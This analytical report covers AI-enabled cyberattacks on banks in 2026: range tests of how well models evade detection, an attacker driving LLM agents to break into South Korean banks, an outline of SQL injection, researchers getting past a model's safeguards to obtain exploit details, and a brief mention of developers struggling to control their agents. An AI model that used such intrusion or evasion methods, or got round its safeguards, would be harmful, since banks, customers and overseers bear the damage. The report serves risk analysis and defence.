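Large banks employ people to watch for intruders day and night. Zero Energy had automatic defences but no such team, and on The Last Ones, setting off an alarm had no consequences for a model. These gaps matter because hiding is the skill that has improved least. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although the newer model was far better at almost everything else. A model with a 52% chance of escaping notice at each of five separate points would get through all five about 4% of the time. But a fast attacker may not need to hide, because an intrusion that takes five hours could be over before a slow security team had decided whether the alarm was real.

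The ranges are also smaller and more ordinary than a bank's network. Zero Energy had no cloud systems and no real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. None of the three ranges simulates a bank. Many large banks keep customers' accounts on mainframes, big central computers running programs that the bank's own staff wrote decades ago, and a model cannot have been trained on code that the bank kept private. That should slow down an attacker, and also a defending model unless the bank lets it read the code. An intruder who steals the code gets the same advantage.

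A model that takes control of a company's network has not yet caused financial harm. Falsifying balances unnoticed would also require understanding how the bank's records fit together and getting past the daily checks against other banks' records. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank had to learn how its staff sent and confirmed payments, and most of their transfers still failed. Stopping payments requires less knowledge, because an intruder with full control can switch the machines off. The tests therefore provide stronger evidence about availability attacks than about integrity attacks.

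## Reports of AI-assisted attacks on banks and of outages from hurried repairs

From late September 2026, someone using AI tools broke into South Korean banks and copied customers' data. In November, customers of some of the largest American banks had trouble reaching their accounts, probably because the banks had damaged their own systems while repairing flaws that AI had found. Neither episode became a financial crisis, but both are more direct evidence than laboratory tests of how AI is already affecting banks.

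### Data thefts in South Korea

The first leak came to light on 30 September. Shinhan Bank said the intrusion had exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). A much smaller lender, Yegaram Savings Bank, reported a leak affecting 40,000 people, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026).

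The attacker got in through minor systems, not the ones that hold customers' balances. The entry point at one bank was a service that loan brokers use to check on applications, and at another it was a system that helps employees work on their phones. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) confirms that the attacker took data.

The effect on the wider financial system is less clear. The country's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC, 2026), describes stolen data and some stolen money but no failed payments. Its summaries give no figures for deposits or bank share prices after the attacks, so they can't show whether savers or investors reacted.

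### What AI did for the attacker

CrowdStrike traced the attacks it studied to a single internet address. The computer there had a folder that anyone could open, which contained instructions in Chinese for a language model on how to test a target's defences. The instructions mentioned a second computer, in Hong Kong, where the attacker had left records of sessions with AI tools. Investigators could therefore read the attacker's requests instead of guessing at AI's role from the speed or style of the attack, as they often have to.

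The main tool was ARTEX, a free program published by a Chinese security engineer. It automates penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. ARTEX uses a language model to choose its actions, and the attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used two other models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents. Because Claude Code can run other companies' models, its use does not show how much of the work Anthropic's models did. None of the three models CrowdStrike named was among those that had solved the hardest laboratory range.

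One of the techniques was SQL injection, in which an attacker makes a website send its database an unintended command. When a broker types in application number 1234, for example, the site looks up every loan with that number in its database. A badly written site copies whatever the visitor types straight into the database command, so an attacker can type "1234, or any other number" in the database's query language and receive everyone's loan records.

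Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team that investigated, described the attacker as fairly unskilled. In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Moon (2026) asked him what AI had enabled the attacker to do, and he replied, "All of it." He also blamed the banks for not testing systems outside their core.

CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. The session records are strong evidence that AI did much of the work, but weaker evidence that the attacks required it, because simple automated tools could carry out SQL injection long before language models existed. AI probably mattered most by increasing the number of institutions one person could attack within a couple of weeks.

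### Doubtful clues about the attacker

*South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. CrowdStrike based this on the use of ARTEX and the instructions in Chinese. Neither is strong evidence of the attacker's language, since anyone can download ARTEX or have instructions translated. The financial motive is better supported, because the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data.

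The personal clues are weaker still. In one session, the attacker asked for a security researcher's CV and gave an age of 26, a Chinese university and a city in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought these details probably described the attacker. But the attacker had first entered a September 2007 birth date, which would make the person 19, and a CV for a false identity would naturally contain invented details. CrowdStrike also published a phone number, and the man who answered it told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter.

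The internet addresses did not identify the attacker either. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that officials had found 33 of them, in at least 12 countries, by 6 October. Police said that most of the 28 addresses they had identified served to hide the attacker's tracks. Some addresses were North Korean, but investigators warned that this did not establish who was responsible, according to Jun (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims*.

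Police had not decided whether they were looking for one person or a group. They increased their team from 28 to 43 people, partly to add specialists in international cooperation, according to Jhoo (2026) in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*.

### Why the number of victims ranges from five to 37

The published counts differ because they cover different dates and different kinds of victim.

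| Date of report | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | At least 7 institutions | Breaches exposing data on at least 68,000 people | Smalley |
| 8 October | At least 5 lenders | Attacks in the previous week | Lee |
| 9 October | At least 9 banks | Banks that disclosed an attack or that local media named as targets | Claims Journal |
| 9 October | 7 firms | Confirmed leaks | Jhoo |
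| 14 October | 16 firms | Confirmed breaches, with about 100,000 records exposed | Financial Services Commission |
| 28 October | 20 firms | Victims publicly identified by then | Jun |
| 5 November | 37 firms | 40 incidents reported between 30 September and 3 November, with about 473,000 records exposed | Financial Services Commission |

The two counts from 9 October are compatible, since a bank can be a target without losing data. Later counts are higher partly because more firms checked their systems and partly because attacks continued. But both of the FSC's counts included four commercial banks. Nearly half of the increase from 16 to 37 came from electronic payment and similar companies, whose number rose from one to ten. Most of the other additions were investment firms and insurers.

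The 37 firms may not all have been attacked by the same party, or with AI. Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, attributes the first 16 cases to suspected AI agents, but the same day the FSC was still investigating whether the incidents were connected and whether the attackers had used AI. The broker Daishin Securities, which lost data on 38,490 customers, noticed suspicious access on 17 October, ten days after CrowdStrike published its findings. Either the first attacker continued despite the publicity or someone else was responsible.

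Reports also conflict about what was in the stolen records. The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) states that they did not include customers' names, national identity numbers or account numbers. The regulator's summary lists all three among the stolen data and says only that no one had reported stolen account passwords. The summary is the better source and is more worrying, because a caller who knows someone's account and identity numbers can easily pass for the bank.

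Thieves also took about one billion won ($745,000) from some smaller firms. *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* (Do Su-hwa, 2026) reports that most of it came from accounts where firms pooled customers' money, such as crypto wallets connected to the internet. No individual customer was known to have lost money at the time of the report. North Korea stole about 2,000 times as much from Bybit in 2025.

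### South Korea's response

The FSC sent every financial firm a list of internet addresses to block and a checklist of basic defences. Of the 555 firms reviewed, 130 (23%) fell short. Common problems were missing patches, software its makers no longer supported and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. The FSC's chairman admitted to Parliament that the official response had been inadequate even in some very basic areas, and a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the five biggest commercial banks.

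The authorities also tried to stop criminals from using the data. On 6 October, they warned customers about phone and loan scams and began a month of special measures. Firms had to run help desks and check online loan applications, new accounts and large transfers more carefully when these involved stolen data.

In November, the FSC went further and ordered about 580 firms to inspect every system that outsiders could reach. A firm that finds a flaw serious enough to expose money or personal data has to suspend the service immediately, according to Do Su-hwa. It can restart an important service before repairing the flaw only if it has other safeguards and its chief executive approves. This rule protects data but causes an outage. If many banks shared the flawed program, the rule might create the disruption a saboteur would want by making them all suspend the same service on the same day.

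Collecting information about firms' weaknesses created another risk. On 9 November, the state-run Financial Security Institute discovered that hackers had broken into the website it used to assess firms' security. The hackers may have obtained information that firms had submitted about their defences, according to The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026), which does not mention AI. An attacker could use such information to identify the firms that would be easiest to break into.

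### Earlier attacks with AI agents

Attackers had aimed AI agents at financial firms a year before the South Korean intrusions, which Smalley calls the first known case of such agents hacking the financial sector. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. The group got into a few of them, though Anthropic did not say whether any were financial. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The AI made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

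The two cases are better evidence than general attack statistics. CrowdStrike reports that intrusions directly controlled by a person rose by 43% at financial institutions worldwide over two years. But there may be more attackers, or they may have become more interested in banks, so the increase doesn't show what AI contributed.

Both campaigns relied on access that the victims did not notice at first. Neither was meant to stop payments, so they provide little evidence of what a saboteur could do with the same tools. The following month, American banks suffered the kind of disruption a saboteur might cause, apparently without being attacked.

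### The American outages

The US outages began on 12 November 2026. Within a week, a Microsoft failure had disrupted email for millions of people, the Federal Aviation Administration had halted flights nationwide and Apple Pay had stopped working for a time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble reaching their money. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages, as did a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence and helps protect government systems.

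Officials said the outages were not connected and there had been no coordinated cyberattack. None of the affected companies or agencies called its outage an attack, and most blamed upgrades that had gone wrong.

Three anonymous people quoted by the *Washington Sun* gave a more specific explanation. They said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that hurried patches for flaws found by AI had caused the outages by temporarily overwhelming the systems. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also blamed badly installed patches for the outages at the banks and the NSA.

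Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, then gave much the same explanation on the record. He said that "real-time" AI security patching was causing the banks' problems and that customers' money was safe (Betz, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, 24 November 2026).

These accounts agree, but they may not be independent. Warner's office could have heard the explanation from the same bank executives who spoke to Congress, and Moynihan runs one of the banks. A bank would also rather admit to being too eager about security than to being careless or under attack. Stronger support comes from Bank of America's disclosure a month earlier, before it needed an excuse, that it had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff repair flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

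| Organisation | What failed | Best evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Banking services | Its chief executive blamed AI security patching, and the bank was known to be repairing flaws found by AI |
| JPMorgan Chase | Some customers' access to their money | Warner's office and anonymous sources blamed patches for the bank outages |
| Wells Fargo | Banking services | Same as for JPMorgan Chase |
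| NSA | A classified internal network | Warner's office and anonymous sources blamed patches |
| Microsoft, Apple and the FAA | Email, iCloud and Apple Pay, and flights | Most of the affected organisations blamed failed upgrades, which may not have involved flaws found by AI |

Hurried patching is the most likely cause of the outages at the three banks, and the evidence for it is strongest at Bank of America. Confirming this would require knowing which patch failed at each bank and who found the flaw it was meant to fix. Moynihan's remark also leaves it unclear whether AI only found the flaws or helped install the repairs too.

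The officials may be right that the outages were not connected, in the sense that nobody coordinated them and no bank's failure caused another's, but the outages could still have had a common cause. If AI had left every bank with a long list of urgent repairs that autumn, several banks were likely to make a serious mistake at about the same time. This would be a version of the "popcorn effect" in which the banks shared a rush to patch rather than a faulty program.

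### How many repairs at once can stop a bank

In October 2026, Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 16% with 170 fixes (1 − 0.999¹⁷⁰) and about 75% with 1,400. The failure rate is invented, and no bank uses all the software Microsoft fixes, but the example shows why a testing routine that was good enough in 2025 might not be in 2026.

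Patches that work separately can also clash. For example, one patch might make a bank's login system require a newer form of encryption while a patch to the payment system still relies on the old one. A set of 170 patches has 14,365 possible pairs, and a set of 1,400 has nearly a million, so staff cannot test them all.

When something breaks, a large batch of patches is harder to undo than a single patch. If staff have installed 50, they can either search for the faulty one while customers wait or remove all 50 and reopen every flaw. By then, attackers may have studied the patches and worked out how to exploit those flaws.

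Installing patches can itself overload a system. Computers often have to restart after a patch, and others have to take over their work in the meantime. Customers who cannot log in try again, which adds to the load. This would fit the claim that the patches overwhelmed the banks' systems, but the sources' account is too general to confirm it.

Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that AI can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else a repair will break. The person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not all the systems it affects. Shah calls the outages a failure of implementation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance sees them as a difficult stage companies have to go through. He compares a bank's patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse.

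The comparison to closing a bridge works best when the bank chooses the time of the outage, but a bad patch can stop payments at the busiest time of the week. Steinhauer expects the number of repairs to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. This forecast depends on AI starting to run out of serious flaws to find.

Attackers could take advantage of the rush to patch. If bad patches were causing outages every week, a bank's staff might at first mistake sabotage for another bad patch and lose hours looking for a faulty update. An attacker could also publish several serious flaws at once to make banks patch in a hurry, which might cause an outage even if the attacker never broke into a bank. There is no sign that anyone did this in November.

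### Outages while AI shares were falling

Shares in AI companies had fallen sharply that month, so the outages are a partial test of the double coincidence. Even an accidental outage might have started a run if investors and depositors were nervous enough.

Neither Forlini nor Stanciuc mentions a rush to withdraw from JPMorgan Chase, which would have been the biggest news of the week if it had matched the run on Silicon Valley Bank. They also give no figures for withdrawals, the cost of borrowing between financial firms or bank share prices, so a smaller reaction remains possible. Customers who could not reach their accounts could not withdraw money online, which might have hidden or delayed some of the reaction.

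Even if there was no reaction at all, the test would not have been severe. A fall in AI shares costs investors money, but it does not necessarily leave banks short of cash, as they were in October 2008. The outages also gave customers no obvious reason to think their balances were wrong, and no hostile state is known to have told them that they were. In terms of the simple run model, the banking system may have been nearly as strong as on a calm day, and the outages may have weakened it only slightly.

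The slow explanation is a better reason for concern. On 18 November, six days after the first outage, Forlini wrote that neither politicians nor businesses had clearly explained what had happened. Moynihan's explanation appeared in the press six days later. The run on Silicon Valley Bank took about a day, so if depositors had panicked in November, an explanation that slow would have come too late.

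The Federal Reserve publishes weekly totals for deposits and for its emergency loans to banks, but these alone would not show whether the outages had any effect, because falling share prices can also lead people to move their money. Share prices fell for customers of every bank, while only some banks had outages. Comparing how deposits changed after 12 November at banks with outages and at banks without them, much as Kotidis and Schreft compared payments, could help separate the effect of the outages from that of the market.

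## What regulators and experts judge, and where they disagree

Supervisors see banks' confidential incident reports and unpublished test results, so they may know things about the danger that outsiders do not. But nobody can check how well they predict financial crises caused by cyberattacks, because there has never been one. Regulators also suffer more for missing a crisis than for issuing an unnecessary warning, which probably makes them warn too often.

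### Three warnings in the summer of 2026

Within five months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, three international bodies published assessments of the danger to finance.

The IMF note by Adrian and colleagues gives the most measured assessment, though its views are not necessarily the IMF's. They argue that AI mainly lets attackers use familiar methods faster and against more targets, especially where many banks share the same software. They therefore think existing defences still work but need strengthening, though they do not rule out a more fundamental overhaul. AI is less effective against software written for a single institution, but banks in poorer countries often buy such software from small suppliers that tend to be slow to fix it.

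The note's evidence that attackers have already become faster comes from CrowdStrike. In 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to another on the same network, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The time fell by about 40%, which means attackers' speed rose by 65%. Adrian and colleagues mistakenly call this a 65% reduction in time. CrowdStrike's figures don't show how much of the change was due to AI.

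The ESRB is more alarmed. Its July note says attackers have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term and that there is no fully effective way to contain the risk. Its General Board had already adopted a formal warning on 25 June, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 16 July. In the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), the ESRB expects defences to improve gradually over the next few years, with elevated risk in the meantime.

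The warning also describes a dilemma banks face if AI reveals too many critical flaws at once. They must either leave some of them open or test the repairs less thoroughly and risk an outage. Less than five months later, several large American banks had outages, most likely because of hurried repairs. This is one of the few predictions in the field that events have tested, and it seems to have been right. It concerned outages, though, and these did not lead to a crisis.

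The third assessment came from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities around the world. On 28 August he wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. His two previous letters had concentrated on other subjects, such as the Middle East conflict and private credit (loans from lenders other than banks), according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

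Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, is stronger than the letter the article quotes. Bailey wrote only that frontier AI might change how fast, widespread and costly cyberattacks are. He added that this could undermine confidence throughout the markets, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers.

In a press release, the FSB (2026) calls cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI models. It also warns about government debt markets, private credit, high asset prices and investors' growing use of borrowed money, but does not rank these dangers against AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), Bailey warned that a large shock, or several at once, could expose a number of these weaknesses together.

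The Bank of England has become more concerned too. Its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* said that advances in frontier AI had increased cyber and operational risks. The November edition called them a more prominent threat to financial stability, citing more sophisticated AI agents, better open models and recent incidents in which developers had trouble controlling their agents. It also concluded that the British financial system had been resilient.

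All these assessments cover attackers' capabilities more than their intentions. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told a Bank of England conference in November that attempts to destabilise the financial system are increasingly likely (Popowicz, 2026, *Ex-intelligence chief warns central banks to be vigilant*). His intelligence background makes him better placed than a bank supervisor to judge intentions, but he was predicting attempts, which may fail.

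### The ESRB's three scenarios

The ESRB wrote its scenarios to help officials discuss how an attack might spread, and attaches no probabilities to them.

In the first scenario, criminals use AI to rob smaller banks, investment firms and crypto companies. Several crypto companies go bankrupt, and the authorities have to take over one bank. Customers of other small banks move their money to larger ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs. People gradually lose trust in smaller institutions, but the system as a whole keeps working.

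In the second, foreign intelligence services break into the systems of most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months. The banks notice odd behaviour in their systems but dismiss it as noise, and central banks remain convinced that nobody has broken in. Payments continue as normal throughout, but foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business from EU banks for years.

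In the third scenario, a hostile state obtains a frontier model and uses it to get into payment, clearing and settlement systems, while intelligence agencies expect an attack on military and energy targets. When the state can no longer hide what it is doing, it attacks earlier than planned and floods the public with false information. It also leaks the model to criminals and activists, who join the attack. Backup arrangements are inadequate, and the financial sector suffers severe short-term and long-term damage.

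In all three of the ESRB's scenarios, the attackers have frontier AI and the EU's defenders lack proper access to it. This reflects a real worry, since Anthropic had withdrawn its latest models from EU institutions, citing American export rules, when the ESRB wrote the note. But the assumption makes each outcome worse, and the ESRB did not write a version in which both sides have similar models. The scenarios also support the request for EU access to new models that the ESRB makes in its warning.

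The third scenario is also unclear about who could carry out such an attack. Its heading describes the attackers as states with second-tier cyber capabilities, while the text describes a highly capable state. If a second-tier state could carry one out with AI's help, there would be many more potential attackers.

Real events resemble the first two scenarios more than the third. The South Korean data thefts hit several small firms, as in the first scenario, although nobody has reported customers moving their deposits. The second scenario is hard to rule out because successful spies leave no public evidence. The third ends in a crisis only if the spare systems fail and the public loses confidence. The ESRB assumes both, so the scenario shows how a crisis could happen but is not evidence that one would.

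### What financial firms told the Bank of England and IOSCO

Twice a year, the Bank of England asks financial firms and some large companies about threats to the British financial system. The executives who answer generally run risk management or treasury departments. They list, in their own words, the five risks that would do the most damage if they happened, and the Bank sorts the answers into categories. The latest results, in the Bank's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), come from the 57 firms (two-thirds of those invited) that answered between 19 January and 16 February 2026.

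| Survey | Named cyberattack | Named AI | Thought a high-impact event within a year had a high or very high probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | 74% | 0% | 62% |
| First half of 2024 | 70% | 14% | 24% |
| Second half of 2025 | 85% | 20% | 19% |
| First half of 2026 | 82% | 32% | 23% |

Concern about cyberattacks has been high for years and hardly changed in the latest survey round. Only geopolitical risk came up more often, at 95%. Of the firms surveyed, 56% put cyberattack among the risks most likely to happen. Yet fewer than a quarter thought a high-impact event of any kind was highly likely within a year, and 93% were fairly or very confident in the financial system's stability. Many executives apparently expect serious attacks but think the system would survive them.

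The share naming AI rose from about 12 of 59 firms to 18 of 57 between the last two surveys. Chance could partly explain a change of six firms, but the rise from zero in early 2023 is too large and steady to be chance. The Bank reports that these respondents were notably concerned about the high share prices of AI companies and about job losses, so hacking was not their main worry.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, got a different result when it surveyed financial institutions and its own members for a March 2025 report. Market participants rated cybersecurity the biggest risk from AI, according to Adrian and colleagues. The results probably differ because IOSCO asked about AI specifically, while the Bank asked about all risks and put each answer in only one category. An answer such as "cyberattacks using AI" may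 therefore have been counted only under cyberattack.

Neither survey gives a probability for a financial crisis caused by an AI-assisted attack. Both took place before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. IOSCO's figures come from a single round, so they cannot show a trend.

### Four views of the danger

The main views are partly compatible, and the ESRB holds two of them.

| View | Who holds it | What has to be true |
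|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks already threaten the whole system | ESRB | Attackers can reach well-defended systems that many firms share |
| Attacks are dangerous mainly when finance is already weak | Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae | On calm days, people treat even a long outage as temporary |
| AI trading or a fall in AI investments is the larger danger | Korinek expects AI agents to cause the next crash, and the Bank's respondents worry about share prices | Many traders act alike, or investors have borrowed too much |
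| Defenders will gain the advantage after a difficult transition | ESRB | Defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers find them |

The ESRB argues that the financial system has been safe partly because serious attacks were expensive, rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped. If AI makes attacks cheap, overlaps become common surprisingly quickly. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outage on any day, independently of the others. Three or more would be down together about once in 18 years. If outages became ten times as frequent, three or more would be down together about once every 13 days. The rates are invented, and three small banks would not bring down the system, but the example shows how a moderate increase in successful attacks could create a new problem of frequent simultaneous outages. Shared software would make overlaps even more frequent.

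UK Finance, which represents British banks and other financial firms, cautioned that tests had not yet shown that frontier models could reliably break into well-defended targets. OpenAI's newest models have since solved the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range. This weakens UK Finance's objection but doesn't refute it, because the range had no human defenders. UK Finance has a reason to play down the threat, since its members would bear the cost of stricter rules, but it also calls the growing number of known flaws a systemic risk in itself.

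Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae would reply that even a successful attack needs a weak financial system to turn it into a crisis. The history of outages supports their view, and the American banks' troubles in November set off no reported run. The ESRB, however, argues that constant attacks could themselves weaken the system by forcing banks to spend more on security, reducing their profits and gradually making customers and investors doubt them. Nobody has measured whether repeated outages make depositors doubt their banks, so this is one of the most useful things researchers could study.

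In practice, the two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Bailey and the Bank of England both describe heavy borrowing by investors, strained government debt markets and high asset prices. If an attack is dangerous mainly when finance is weak, as Danielsson and colleagues argue, those conditions would make an attack in late 2026 more dangerous than the same attack in a quieter year.

The value of AI investments could fall without any cyberattack. Falling asset prices and bad loans have caused many financial crises, while no cyberattack has caused one. AI companies and their suppliers are borrowing heavily and investing in one another. The Bank of England estimates that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*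 (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank calls the financing increasingly complex, circular and opaque, which makes it hard to know who would lose money if AI companies earned less than expected.

Markets have coped so far, although expectations about AI companies' earnings swung repeatedly in the second half of 2026 and some price moves became self-reinforcing. The Bank of England found that little of the trouble spread from one market to another. The Bank does not rank an AI investment bust above a cyberattack, and Milliken and Seers reported in July, in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*, that it regarded both as growing threats.

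Cyberwar and market instability could also happen together. Some of the cloud companies that banks depend on have invested in AI developers. A long outage at one of these cloud companies could stop banks' services and, if it alarmed investors, bring down the price of AI shares. A hostile state might also wait for an investment bust to weaken the market before attacking.

The ESRB expects defenders to eventually gain more from AI than attackers do. It reasons that earlier technologies followed the same pattern, but gives no examples. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is less optimistic because he thinks attacks are easier to automate than defence. Adrian and colleagues say only that operational resilience needs urgent attention until attackers and defenders reach a new balance.

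The length of the transition matters as much as its outcome. If the chance of a crisis caused by an attack were 2% a year during the transition, the total risk would be about 6% over three years and 26% over 15. The ESRB's timeline of "the next few years" is plausible for companies that can update their software quickly, but some banks have spent decades failing to replace their oldest systems.

### How far the warnings rest on the same evidence

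Several official bodies have reached similar conclusions, but not independently. The ESRB's formal warning is based on its own note. The European Supervisory Authorities, the EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, then supported the warning in a press release, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The heads of those agencies sit on the ESRB's General Board. Bailey leads both the Bank of England and the FSB, so the Bank's July report and his August letter should not count as separate opinions either.

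The bodies also draw on much of the same technical evidence. The ESRB note uses one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI as its examples, and its only chart comes from the AI Security Institute. Adrian and colleagues also cite Anthropic and the institute, along with the security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant. Even UK Finance, the most cautious of them, relies on the institute's tests and on Anthropic's count of 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of these to the software's maintainers.

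A small exaggeration can therefore spread widely. The ESRB writes that the latest models can complete every step of the institute's simulated attack, whereas those from late 2025 completed 34% on average. This compares the new models' best attempts with the old models' average. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps, or 69%, a smaller but still large improvement. The ESRB acknowledges in a footnote that there is little data on how the models perform in the real world.

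Suppose an official body is twice as likely to issue a warning if the danger is real as if it is not, and an observer initially puts the chance that it is real at 1 in 11. Five independent warnings would raise that chance to 76%. If all five simply repeated one test result, they would raise it only to 17%, the same as a single warning. The value of the official warnings is between these two cases, because the bodies share technical sources but also know their own banks and markets.

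Newer and harder tests have confirmed the bodies' shared judgement that AI can attack computer networks. The bodies also agree that such attacks could cause a financial crisis, but no comparable evidence supports this. Adrian and colleagues cite outages that the financial system survived, and the ESRB uses its own hypothetical scenarios.

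## Which defences work, and how well

An attack has to succeed at all five steps in the chain to cause a financial crisis, so even a defence that often fails can be worth having. Defenders have become much better at finding flaws, and central banks have long experience of supplying cash. Banks have far less practice at restoring falsified records, and more cash does not help them do it.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

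Developers can search for flaws by giving an AI model their program's code. The model suggests ways an attacker could get in and tests them on a copy of the program. The developers then confirm the flaws and write patches. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that selected organisations could do this with Mythos Preview before attackers had an equally capable model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The project's model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

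Repairs lagged far behind discovery. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the rating. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Across all severities, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws (6%), according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

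The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds these figures suspicious and objects that Anthropic will not release the details. Timing explains some of the gap, since the project was only six weeks old and developers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up, and more time alone will not solve that problem.

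Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A bank can do the same with programs its own staff wrote, but has to wait for suppliers to fix the rest. Meanwhile, it has to keep its list of unrepaired flaws secret.

### Who can use the strongest models

Early access to an AI model gives defenders a head start only if they get it before attackers do, and few banks had access to Mythos at first. In April, JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had confirmed as a user, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026). Four other large American banks reportedly had access, but senior European bankers and regulators knew of no European bank that did. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) reported that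 Anthropic planned to give European and British banks access.

Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* lists France, Germany, Italy and Spain among them, but the ESRB noted that some EU members were still left out. Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, announced that it had joined, according to SecurityWeek.

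On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted defenders. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including American banks.

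The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the controls took a tool away from defenders without denying attackers anything they couldn't get from other models, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

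On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, expected to number more than 100 (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its partners abroad. The ESRB's July note describes access as suspended, but that was out of date when the note was published.

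The controls lasted 18 days. About five months after Mythos 5 came out, the open Chinese model Kimi matched it. The controls therefore used up roughly an eighth of the head start that Mythos 5 gave defenders, and more for defenders abroad who had to wait longer.

In December 2026, access depends mainly on vetting. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes its newest model of this kind as available to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access:

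| Level | Permitted work | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents and confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as transfers between banks | None |

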